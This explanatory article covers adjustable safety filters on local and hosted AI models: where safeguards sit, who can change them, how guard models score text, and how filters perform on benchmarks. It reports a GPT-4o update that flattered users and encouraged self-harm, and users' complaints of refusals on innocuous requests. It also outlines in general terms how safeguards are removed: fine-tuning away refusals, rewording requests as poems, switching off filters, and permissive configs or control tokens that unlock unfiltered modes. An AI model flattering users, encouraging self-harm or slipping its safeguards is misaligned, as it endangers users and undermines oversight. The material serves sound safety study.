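# User-adjustable safety filters on locally run AI models

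## What safeguards does a locally run model have, and who can change them?

A locally run AI model works on hardware that its user controls, such as a laptop, phone or office server. The user first downloads the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that a developer set during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A program called the runtime then loads the weights into memory and does the arithmetic. For a language model, the runtime splits the typed text into short pieces called tokens, uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The runtime can do all this without an internet connection. Models whose weights anyone can download, run and alter are called open-weight models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI all publish some, and copies compressed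 through a process called quantization fit on ordinary computers.

Most reasons for running a model locally have nothing to do with safety filters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions keeping sensitive data off other companies' servers and adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking.

A locally run model has no provider overseeing its use. When someone types a question into ChatGPT or Gemini, a company receives it, can check it, and can later change what it allows. No company does this for a local model, and the companies that made the model "have no idea how they're being used", according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). How strict the safety filter is, or whether there is one, therefore depends on what came with the download and what someone at the user's end has added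 or removed. Open-weight models aren't always run locally, and when a cloud company hosts one for its customers, that company is the provider.

### One request, and the places where something could stop it

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. It can be applied in four places: the training data, the model's trained refusals, written instructions, or a filter outside the model. Any of these could affect how the model responds to a question such as "How much paracetamol is it dangerous to take at once?", which might come from a nurse, the parent of a toddler who has found the medicine cabinet, a person in crisis, or a poisoner.

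Before training a model, its developer can curate the training data, removing certain documents so that the model never learns what they contain. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. The paper concludes from the experiments so far that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, but that filtering for niche topics, or for habits such as toxicity, does not. One filtering pipeline it describes used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run that followed, but also removed many harmless documents. Curation would not stop a model from answering the paracetamol question, because the answer is in ordinary pharmacy literature,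 which no sensible filter would remove. Only the original developer can decide how to curate the data. Someone who later holds the weights can try to teach the model the missing material, but that takes suitable documents, computing power and a working knowledge of how to train models.

Another safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests. After pretraining, the developer has people rate the model's answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. The developer also writes trick prompts and trains the model to refuse them. No separate setting turns these refusals off, because the tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. WXXI News reports that some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that the model refuses innocuous ones. It also reports that rewording a refused request, for example as a poem, can get the model to comply.

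Anyone who has a model's weights can change its refusals by altering those weights. This once took time and deep expertise, and now takes much less of both. Only one person needs to do it, because everyone else can download the altered weights as easily as the originals. The change can also happen by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless material) was enough to bring out harmful behaviour in a model that had been fairly safe as released. A clinic that trains a model on its own notes may therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

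Another safeguard is written instructions, which the runtime can place before whatever the person types. These can include a safety config, which describes what the model may and may not produce. For example, the config might tell the model to answer questions about medicines but to give a crisis line if the writer seems distressed. Anyone who can open a local model's settings can rewrite or delete the config without technical skill. The config also works only as far as the model's training makes it follow instructions, and nothing checks whether it did.

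An external filter is separate software that checks the question before the model receives it, the answer before the person reads it, or both. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. For the paracetamol question, checking the answer is more useful because the filter can assess what the model actually wrote, which might be a leaflet-style warning or something much worse. Some filters are small classifiers that give the text a score. Others are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or an answer is unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a guard model that takes a policy written by the developer and the content to be judged, then returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers decide "how, if at all" to use the verdict. On a home computer, the verdict has no effect unless another program acts on it, and the computer's owner chooses which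 programs to run.

The owner can switch such a filter off without any knowledge of machine learning, by changing a setting or not starting the filter. Casper and colleagues consider external safeguards valuable to release alongside open-weight models. However, they leave output filters out of their catalogue of safeguards for such models because external safeguards are "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model.

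Few people will disable a filter on a locally run model, because often there isn't one. OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied the company's open-weight models, that some developers and businesses will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. A newly downloaded language model typically has only the safeguards its developer built in through the training data and refusal training, and perhaps a default instruction. Somebody has to install a filter separately, and running it takes more computing power, which a laptop that can barely run one model may not have.

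### The same request on a hosted service

On a hosted service a safeguard can sit in all the same places, but different people control them.

| Where the safeguard sits | Who can change it on a hosted service | Who can change it on a locally run model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The provider, before training | The original developer, before training; afterwards, a skilled person can try to train the missing material back in |
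| Trained refusals | The provider | Anyone who alters the weights or downloads an altered copy |
| Written instructions | The provider and the app's developer | Anyone who can open the settings |
| Filters on input and output | The provider; the app's developer within limits | Anyone who controls the software on the machine |

Developers can adjust the safety filters on Google's Gemini, but Google keeps control of them. Developers who build apps on Gemini don't have the model's weights. Their apps send text to Google's servers, where classifiers evaluate first the prompt and then the response, according to Google's guide for app developers, *Understand and configure safety settings*. The model produces nothing if the prompt fails, and the app gets an empty or redacted answer if the response fails.

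Google's *Safety settings*, the current documentation for programs that call Gemini directly, lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the filters). For each, the developer picks a level: "Block most", "Block some", "Block few" or "Off". The default has been "Off" since Gemini 2.5 because Google considers the model's own behaviour safe enough for most uses.

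The protections that stay on at every setting form the floor, the least strict level the system allows. Google always blocks content that endangers children. Its guide for app developers gives a longer list of fixed protections, which also covers cyberattacks, dangerous weapons, and responses that risk exposing sensitive personal data such as national ID numbers. Google's pages also differ on which categories are adjustable. The guide lists four main ones, plus one for election-related content on some models and in some regions, but none for jailbreaks. The paracetamol question might fall under "dangerous content", which Google defines to include instructions for self-harm. If so, the developer's setting decides whether a filter stops it. At Off, the answer depends on the model's trained behaviour and the fixed protections.

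Google also monitors use of its models after the developer has chosen the filter settings. Under its *Abuse monitoring* rules, automated systems scan use of the Gemini API (the interface through which other programs reach the model), and Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days. Employees may review flagged material, and the company can limit, suspend or permanently close a customer's access. On Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, Google by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for its ordinary models. Still, a person who turns off every adjustable filter on Gemini has an account that Google can close, unlike someone who does the same with a model run at home.

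The provider can also change the filters without customers installing anything. An earlier version of Google's settings page offered a filter for election-related queries in place of the current jailbreak filter. At the time, some models also blocked content with a medium or higher probability of harm by default. At least on Google Cloud, Google limits such changes by promising in *Safety and content filters* not to update the adjustable filter for a model version already released, so a new filter arrives with a new model.

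A developer cannot roll back a model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month. The company acknowledges in the model card that once the weights are released, determined attackers could train the model to stop refusing requests, and OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access. It can publish a better version, but the people with the most reason to keep using the old one can do so.

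### Who counts as "the user"

"User-adjustable" can refer to at least three people: the one typing, the developer of the app, and the administrator of the device or account.

Google's documentation nearly always assumes that the developer adjusts the filter. The setting is a few lines in the app's code, and users get a slider only if the developer builds one. In Google's own example, a video game maker decides to allow more "dangerous" dialogue, and the player has no part in that decision. Users do get sliders in AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models. On Google Cloud, administrators can stop colleagues from enabling certain advanced models from other companies, which restricts access to those models but doesn't change their filters. Developers, users and administrators can't go below Google's minimum level of filtering.

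A local model has no floor of that sort, and the three roles often belong to one person. An adult who downloads a model to their own laptop types the questions, picks the software and has the administrator's password. On a school laptop, by contrast, the pupil types the questions, a software company wrote the tutoring app and its filter, and the school's IT department controls the machine. The filter is a set of files on a disk the pupil can use. Whichever AI model is running, the pupil can get rid of the filter if the operating system lets their account change those files or install a different program.

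### Three people with the same question

A person's role determines which safeguards they can change, but which ones they will try to change depends on their motives. As with roles, it helps to distinguish three kinds of people by motive.

Three kinds of people might want to change a model's filters. The first wants protection, such as a parent setting up the family computer, or a person who has been through a crisis and doesn't want the model to tell them a lethal dose if they ask on a bad night. The second is annoyed by false alarms, in which a filter blocks acceptable content, such as a nurse's clinical question or a novelist's poisoning scene. Bengio and colleagues give a harder case, a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats, which a defender and an attacker might word identically. The third intends harm.

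A filter on a home computer can work very well for a person who wants protection, because that person isn't trying to get around it. The filter has to catch most of the unwanted material that turns up by accident, and how easily its owner could switch it off hardly matters while the owner wants it on. A parent is in a weaker position if the child disagrees, and then the administrator's password matters. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks defeat them.

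The nurse isn't an attacker either, but she has a reason to change the filter. If she can relax it for medical questions and leave the rest alone, she probably will. If she can only keep the whole filter or turn it off, she may be tempted to turn it off, which would also remove protections she never objected to.

The same filter can't stop someone who intends harm, because that person owns the computer, can try as often as they like in private, and needs to succeed only once. Trained refusals last somewhat longer, but Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defender can at most hope to make the work sufficiently laborious. That may still help, since Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard; their concern is the highly motivated few. How much it helps depends on how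 laborious the work is, and on whether someone else has already done it and shared the result.

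## How does a filter with an adjustable level work?

Most adjustable filters give a piece of text a score or a label, then compare that result with a setting someone has chosen. Changing the level changes only the comparison, so it requires no retraining. Some newer systems instead take a written description of what to block. Researchers have also trained the models that write the answers to follow such a description without a separate filter.

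### From text to a probability

A guard model scores possible next tokens in the same way as the model it checks. Suppose it has to check the paracetamol question before a local model receives it. The filter's software puts the question inside a longer prompt, with instructions to judge whether it is safe and a list of the kinds of content that count as unsafe. The guard model then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses only the scores for "unsafe" and "safe".

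Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, and Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn these two scores into a probability with the same formula:

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

Here u is the score for "unsafe", s is the score for "safe" and e is about 2.718. Raising e to each score makes both numbers positive, and dividing by their sum puts the result between 0 and 1. The result depends only on the difference between the scores, because the formula equals 1 / (1 + e^(s − u)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the paracetamol question scored 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.0 for "safe" (invented numbers), the probability would be about 0.31.

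The filter blocks the text if this probability is at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3 it would block the paracetamol question, and at 0.5 it would let the question through. A lower threshold blocks everything a higher one blocks, and usually more.

It is harder to know how far to move the threshold, because a filter's scores look like probabilities but can't be relied on as such. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) uses the standard test, calibration. If a filter is well calibrated, about 30% of the texts it scores at 0.3 are unsafe. The paper argues that guard models usually fall short of this in one of two ways. Models trained to give a plain verdict tend to produce scores very close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 may change almost nothing. Models that reason at length about a policy often produce scores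 that vary too little between texts, so a small move can change many decisions.

### Why strict settings are irritating

Besides raising false alarms, a filter can miss content, which means letting through something it should have blocked. Researchers usually summarise both kinds of mistake with three numbers:

- Recall is the share of harmful content that the filter blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked content that really was harmful.
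- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

In an invented example, people send a model 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. A strict setting catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the other 980. A loose setting catches 70% and wrongly blocks 1%.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 19 | 14 |
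| Misses | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| Precision | 16% | 58% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The strict filter blocks only one acceptable request in ten, yet five out of six of its blocks are false alarms. Acceptable requests outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so a tenth of them is still more than all the harmful requests combined. In a household where 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful, the same setting would produce more than 50 false alarms for every correct block.

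The nurse and the crime novelist would probably get far more than their share of these false alarms, because a guard model is more likely to give a high score to a question about overdoses than to one about train times.

The strict setting catches five more harmful requests than the loose one but raises 88 more false alarms, or nearly 18 for each extra catch. It is worth having only for someone who thinks a miss is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. A person who fears what they might ask on a bad night could easily think so, since a single answer might lead to their death, but the nurse almost certainly doesn't. Someone who intends harm has to make more attempts under the strict setting. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 tries would give slightly better than even odds of success.

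F1 scores from published tests can be misleading because test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful material than ordinary use does. If 500 of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the strict setting would have an F1 of 0.93 and the loose one 0.82, reversing their order without any change in the filter. Half of FlexBench, the test set Ding and colleagues built, is benign. That balance is sensible because a test needs enough examples of both harmful and benign material, but it means that a home user can't judge from a high F1 how often the filter will block harmless requests.

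### Two levels from a third label

Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. The model's strict level treats this content as unsafe, and its loose level treats it as safe. The model outputs a short text with the label and a category, such as violence or self-harm. If it is checking an answer, it also reports whether the answering model refused.

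The team had over a million training examples but few that clearly belonged in the middle, so it created the "controversial" label from disagreements between models. It split the data into two halves and trained two guard models on each, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one was more likely than the other to label an example unsafe. Each pair then labelled the half it hadn't been trained on, and an example became "controversial" if the two labels differed.

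The team's account of this step is inconsistent. The team first reports that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but then describes the stricter model of each pair as the one with extra safe examples. The first result is the expected one, because a model trained mostly on safe examples learns to expect them. The method works either way, because it needs only two models that differ. The "controversial" label therefore marks texts on which the two models disagreed, which aren't necessarily texts a person would call mildly harmful.

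A filter that checks finished answers can't run until the answering model is done, which can take a while on a slow computer. One version of Qwen3Guard instead classifies each token as the answering model produces it, so the software can stop an answer partway through. The smallest Qwen3Guard models have 0.6 billion parameters, few enough to run on a laptop.

### A score for severity

With only two levels, a user has to accept or reject all of the controversial band. A user could set a threshold on the probability of "unsafe" at any value, but that probability measures how sure the guard model is, not how bad the content is. A guard model might be almost certain that a mild insult breaks a rule against harassment, but unsure about a vague question that could be a step towards a mass poisoning. Raising the threshold would let the vague question through before the insult, which few people would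 want.

FlexGuard, a guard model built by Ding and colleagues, is meant to measure severity directly. It outputs its reasoning, a category and a score from 0 to 100. The scale has five bands of 20 points each: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Under the suggested thresholds, a strict filter blocks scores of 20 and above, which allows only benign content. A moderate filter blocks from 40, and a loose one blocks from 60, which stops only high and extreme content.

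Training FlexGuard required examples with severity scores, but most public datasets label examples only as "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers had a larger language model score each example against a written rubric, then adjusted the scores to between 0 and 40 for examples labelled safe and between 40 and 100 for those labelled unsafe. A raw score of 50 therefore became 20 for a "safe" example and 70 for an "unsafe" one. FlexGuard first learned to imitate these scores and the reasoning behind them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right category and for getting close to the target score.

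The middle threshold therefore reproduces the line between safe and unsafe that the makers of the datasets drew, rather than marking a neutral midpoint. The larger model's judgement also limits how accurate the scores are. After the adjustment, that model agreed with human annotators on 72% of prompts and 65% of answers in a sample of 1,000, although it usually ranked examples in much the same order as people. A user can expect the filter to separate mild content from severe, but it will often misclassify borderline texts.

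Someone who doesn't like the suggested thresholds can label a small set of examples and have the software try every threshold from 0 to 100 and keep the one with the best F1. The share of harmful examples in the set should be about the same as in actual use. In the invented example above, this procedure would choose the strict setting if half of the requests were harmful and the loose one if 2% were.

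### Switches for categories

A single level for all categories doesn't help the nurse much, because she objects only to blocks on medical questions. Wang and Li's OpenGuardrails lets the software send a list of active categories and a threshold with each text to be checked. For example, a bank could concentrate on leaks of customer data, while a creative-writing site could turn off the politics category.

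The threshold applies to the probability of "unsafe" from the formula above. Wang and Li call thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 "low", "medium" and "high", so the "high" setting blocks the least. Elsewhere in the paper, high sensitivity means that the filter acts on weaker signs of danger, which requires a low threshold. Anyone who builds a slider from these names could easily reverse it by mistake.

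Ding and colleagues set thresholds on the scores of Qwen3Guard's answer tokens. Wang and Li had argued that Qwen3Guard can't have a continuous threshold because it writes its verdict inside a longer text, and they present having one as an advantage of OpenGuardrails. The advantage is probably convenience, since OpenGuardrails produces its verdict as the first token and software can use that token's score directly.

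Switching off a category may do less than the user expects. Jiang and colleagues tested this with their own model, which scores answers against a written list of forbidden categories. Examples that broke a single rule got an average "unsafe" score of 0.84 under the full list. Deleting the relevant category lowered the score by only 0.13, while replacing it with a rule that expressly allowed such content lowered it by 0.71. They attribute what remained to common safety norms that the model had learned in training. They didn't test OpenGuardrails, but any guard model that reads its categories from a prompt could behave the same way. If so, a nurse would do better with a rule that permits questions about doses than with a list that leaves out medicine.

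### Written rules

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard uses a written policy instead of a threshold. The user puts the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for instructions, and specifies there what form the verdict should take, such as 0 or 1. The user can make the filter stricter or looser by rewriting the policy.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few short examples close to the line. It advises against ambiguous words like "usually". The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but 400 to 600, roughly a page of text, worked better in early tests. Checking several policies at once made the model slightly less accurate. Its "reasoning effort" setting (low, medium or high) controls how long it reasons, not how much it blocks.

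Writing such a policy from scratch would be a lot to ask of a parent. OpenAI has published a set for teenagers that covers topics such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. The policy on dangerous activities blocks instructions and encouragement but allows an explanation of why taking too much of a medicine is dangerous and advice to call poison control. A filter that follows it should pass a cautious answer to the paracetamol question and block one that encourages a dare. OpenAI warns that the model may need more time and computing power than other classifiers, and uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to the model. The company also expects a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples to do better at its particular task.

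Changing a filter's threshold is guaranteed to shift its strictness in a known direction, but rewriting its policy may not. When Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite guidelines in steps from strict to lenient, the share of unsafe examples that a classifier caught didn't move consistently in one direction, partly because the rewrites didn't always allow and forbid what the researchers had asked for. They kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be statistically confident that the stricter one caught over 95% of what the more lenient one caught. A home user who softens a sentence in a policy has no such check, and would have to try the new version on some examples to see what it does.

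Guard models that accept written policies differ in what they do with a policy and in what they return, so a policy written for one may need rewriting for another. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such models, treats the whole approach as still poorly defined because of these differences.

### Training the answering model to follow a config

All of these filters are separate from the answering model, so they can only block text. If the model refuses to write the novelist's poisoning scene, loosening the filter won't help. If a filter blocks a story over one forbidden detail, the user loses the whole story.

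In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained the answering model itself to follow a safety config in its instructions. One of their configs, for a games company, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, rules out alcoholic drinks. When asked under the publisher's config for a story about someone who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea.

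The training method, CoSAlign, starts from about 40,000 prompts, some risky and some harmless. The researchers sorted the risks into eight categories, which gives 256 possible combinations of allowed and forbidden content. They then wrote ten templates for turning a combination into a config in ordinary English. They paired each prompt with four configs, chosen so that it would be acceptable under some but not others. Without that variety, a model could learn to ignore the config.

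Next they collected varied answers to each pair from GPT-4o and from a version of it whose refusals they had largely trained away. Other language models checked which risks each answer contained and whether it addressed the request. An answer got a small penalty for each allowed risk, a medium penalty for failing to address the request and a large penalty for each forbidden risk. Refusing therefore scores better than breaking the config but worse than answering with content the config permits.

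The penalties produced 122,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The model first learned to imitate the better answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization then used both answers in each pair to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the CoSA-Score to measure the result. Each answer gets a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1, and a safety score f, which is 1 if the answer keeps to the config and −1 if it doesn't. The CoSA-Score is the average of h × f. A fully helpful answer counts as 1 if it keeps to the config and −1 if it doesn't, while a refusal counts as 0. A model that is equally helpful every time but breaks the config in half of its answers therefore scores 0, the same as a model that always refuses.

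The main test used 3,200 prompts and eight configs, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on the five configs built from categories that it had met in training:

| Version of the model | CoSA-Score | Helpful and within the config | Helpful but breaks the config |
|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the instructions, no extra training | 0.18 | 23.7% | 2.0% |
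| The same, with five example answers | 0.22 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| CoSAlign, first stage only | 0.24 | 47.5% | 17.2% |
| CoSAlign, both stages | 0.41 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Both stages, plus a check of each answer | 0.37 | 45.5% | 3.0% |

Training more than doubled the share of answers that were both helpful and acceptable, but it also raised the share that broke the config from 2.0% to 5.2%. Someone who cares only about protection would therefore be better off with the untrained model, which refuses more. The last row shows the results with a filter, where the trained model checked its own answers against the config and replaced those it judged to be violations with refusals. This removed some violations but also some good answers.

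The model scored lower, at 0.29, on configs that involved categories held back from training, but this was still about twice the best result for the same model without CoSAlign's training. In a smaller test, people judged answers to 200 hand-written prompts under five realistic configs. They found 77% of the trained model's answers helpful and acceptable, and 8% helpful but in breach of the config. The model's average score on four tests of general ability fell by less than one point out of 100.

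Zhang and colleagues also tried a Llama model whose refusals they had removed, giving it the config as an instruction. It scored −0.09 because over a third of its answers were helpful but broke the config. This suggests that if a user tired of false alarms removed a model's refusals and wrote their own rules instead, the model wouldn't reliably follow them, at least with a model of that size.

### Who may edit the config?

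The researchers expect a provider to accept configs only from authorised people, such as safety experts at the games company, and to review each config and change it if necessary. Ordinary users then get a version with the config already in place, and the adjustable model itself is "never directly exposed to the end users".

This arrangement fails on a user's own machine because no provider reviews the configuration and anyone who can open the settings can change it.

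That is no problem for an adult who wants protection, or for the nurse, who can permit questions about doses without changing anything else. A child on the family computer is a harder case. If the child can type only into the chat window, the config stays as the parent set it, although a message might still get the model to ignore it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest also training the model to give the config priority over anything a user types. That training doesn't help if the child can open the settings and change the config.

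Such a model would be convenient for someone who intends harm, because it is trained to produce risky content whenever the config allows it. A permissive config could therefore do some of what otherwise requires altering the weights. Zhang and colleagues recognise that people might write configs to get around ethical limits, and rely on the review process to stop them. The trained model did as well as the original on four standard safety tests, but those tests consist of harmful requests rather than harmful configs, so they don't establish what the model would produce under a harmful config.

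Later work explores other ways to switch safety behaviour while a model runs. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes a model that changes its behaviour when its instructions contain a control token. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026), which proposes its own system with separate rules for each category of risk, reports that the token can select constructive answers, refusals or an unfiltered mode meant for safety testing. The token works like a password and needs the same protection as hidden instructions. A company can keep the token on its servers, but an app that runs on the user's computer has to store it there, where the owner can look for it, along with weights that already contain the unfiltered mode.

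A different approach keeps the safety training in an add-on module. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes modules that reuse the main model's internal calculations. A user can adjust the strength of these modules as the model runs. The researchers tested them on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with no safety training of its own, so that any improvement would come from the module. A user who turned the module off would therefore have a model with no trained refusals.

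*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by starting from models that already refuse harmful requests and only adding restrictions. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few extra vectors (lists of numbers) for each restricted category. The software switches on a restriction by placing that category's vectors before the user's text. The five categories are addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, and the test requests are ones that mainstream models normally answer but that a parent might want blocked. A person who removes the vectors is left with the original model, which still refuses harmful requests.

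The vectors also worked much better than written instructions when several restrictions applied at once. With instructions, Llama-3.1-8B refused 77% of the requests it was supposed to refuse when one category was active, but only 45% when four were. With five vectors per category, it refused nearly all of them in every case and wrongly refused 2% to 4% of other requests. The researchers tested the same five kinds of requests that they used in training, so new topics might be harder. A parent can't create a new category by describing it, because each one needs its own training examples.

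Jiang and colleagues go back to training a policy into the weights, but make it easier to change the policy between training runs. Their scoring model reads a config and rates answers against it. They used those ratings to train separate copies of an open-weight model, Mistral-7B, for configs from the *Controllable Safety Alignment* test. The copies tended to be more helpful than ones trained with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, but not always safer. Under the Arab publisher's config, the helpfulness score rose from 3.8 to 4.75 while the safety score fell from 0.92 to 0.77. To loosen such a copy, a user would have to retrain it or download another one instead of editing a text file, which makes a casual change harder for both the child and the nurse.

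## Does a filter stay accurate when its level is changed?

Most filters are less accurate at some levels than at others, even when someone resets the threshold for each level. The size of the difference is harder to determine because the F1 score also depends on the share of harmful material in the test.

### One set of texts, three sets of right answers

Most test sets label each text only as safe or unsafe, so they can't be used to check whether a filter is accurate at several levels. FlexBench, which Ding and colleagues published alongside FlexGuard in February 2026, can be used for this. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-answer pairs, all in English and from existing public test sets. Half of each group is benign, and the rest is split evenly between low, moderate, high and extreme severity. Whether a text should be blocked depends on the level, along the same lines as FlexGuard's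 suggested thresholds, so blocking a mildly harmful prompt is correct at the strict level but a false alarm at the loose level.

A language model first labelled each text with a category and a severity. Five trained annotators then checked and corrected the labels in two rounds, and a sixth, more senior annotator settled disagreements. The model's label matched the human label for 70% of prompts and 63% of answers. Starting from the model's labels let each annotator handle about 90 texts an hour instead of 25, but people who correct a suggested label may be swayed by it.

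The researchers gave existing filters a fair chance to adapt. For guard models with a plain verdict, they tuned the threshold for the best F1 at each level, using a separate set of 400 labelled examples. They gave hosted models such as GPT-5 written criteria for each level instead. These are the F1 scores for prompts, each an average of three runs:

| Filter | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
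| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, suggested thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5 with written criteria | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Blocking everything (calculated) | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard's score fell by 16 points when its setting was changed from strict to loose, which the paper gives as 19.2% of the strict score. WildGuard lost almost 20 points, while FlexGuard with tuned thresholds lost fewer than 6.

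### How much of the drop is real?

Some of the drop occurs because F1 tends to fall when harmful prompts are a smaller share of the test. They make up 50% of FlexBench at the strict level, 37.5% at moderate and 25% at loose, because fewer severities count as harmful. A filter that missed 17% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 17% of acceptable ones at every level would have an F1 of 83 at strict, 79 at moderate and 71 at loose. Qwen3Guard scored 83, 75 and 67, so the changing mix could explain most of its drop. The published tables give only F1, without separate figures for misses and false alarms, so the size of this effect can't be calculated from them.

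The mix can't explain differences between filters at the same level, because the filters were tested on the same prompts. FlexGuard beat Qwen3Guard by 11 points at the loose level but by only 1 point at the strict level.

The table's last row shows another problem with F1. LlamaGuard3, a guard model from Meta, scored 48.3 at the strict level before tuning and 66.7 afterwards, which is exactly what a filter would score by blocking every prompt. Apparently no other threshold scored higher than one that blocked everything, so tuning raised the F1 score but made the filter unusable.

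The pattern was different for answers. Qwen3Guard scored 69.2 at strict, 81.2 at moderate and 79.5 at loose, and FlexGuard scored 75.8, 82.7 and 82.4. Both did worst at strict, even though the larger share of harmful text there should have helped them. At that level, Qwen3Guard scored less than three points higher than a filter that blocks everything. Strict filtering depends on separating mildly harmful text from benign text, which is probably harder in a long answer than in a short request.

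FlexGuard's lead calls for some caution because its makers also built the test, FlexBench. They used the same scoring rubrics to label FlexBench and to produce FlexGuard's training scores, so FlexGuard had learned the definition of severity that the test uses. Nearly a third of the test prompts also come from the two collections that supplied FlexGuard's training data, although they removed exact duplicates.

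Training on severity seems to help, at least on this test. The same underlying model averaged 64 on prompts across the three levels when the researchers trained it only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels, compared with 82 for FlexGuard. But on five public sets of prompts with ordinary safe/unsafe labels, FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard's loose level both averaged 84. FlexGuard's advantage therefore seems to be in following a severity scale like its own rather than in detecting harmful prompts in general.

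FlexBench also has no separate category for self-harm, so its scores are weak evidence of how well any of these filters would protect someone who has been through a crisis.

### Test sets that disagree about what is unsafe

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives scores for the model's two built-in levels on seven public sets of English prompts. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the F1 scores were:

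| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |

Loosening the filter raised its score on ToxicChat by 14 points and lowered it on Aegis by 15. The model was the same, but the test sets' labellers followed different rules. Those for Aegis marked much borderline content as unsafe, while those for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation were more permissive. The level hardly affects the score on the other two test sets.

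The Qwen team suspects that the makers of these datasets disagree about when a filter should step in. Some would let a borderline prompt through because the model may well answer it safely, while others would block it before the model sees it. Under the first approach, a filter should pass the paracetamol question and check the model's answer. Under the second, it might block the question, and that would be scored as correct on a test set labelled that way.

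The report's average for this model, 90.0, uses whichever level scored better on each test set. A home user has to pick a level without knowing whose labels match their views. With either level fixed, the average over the same seven sets is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the best competing model.

A guard model also reflects its developer's view of which topics need filtering. On the Qwen team's own test of politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 on its strict setting and 72.3 on its loose setting, while LlamaGuard3 scored 19.8. Someone who downloads Qwen3Guard for a family computer gets that political category even if they don't want it. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models across eight fields and found that models tend to do well in particular fields, so a good score on social media posts is weak evidence of accuracy on medical questions.

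### Can a few examples of one's own set the threshold?

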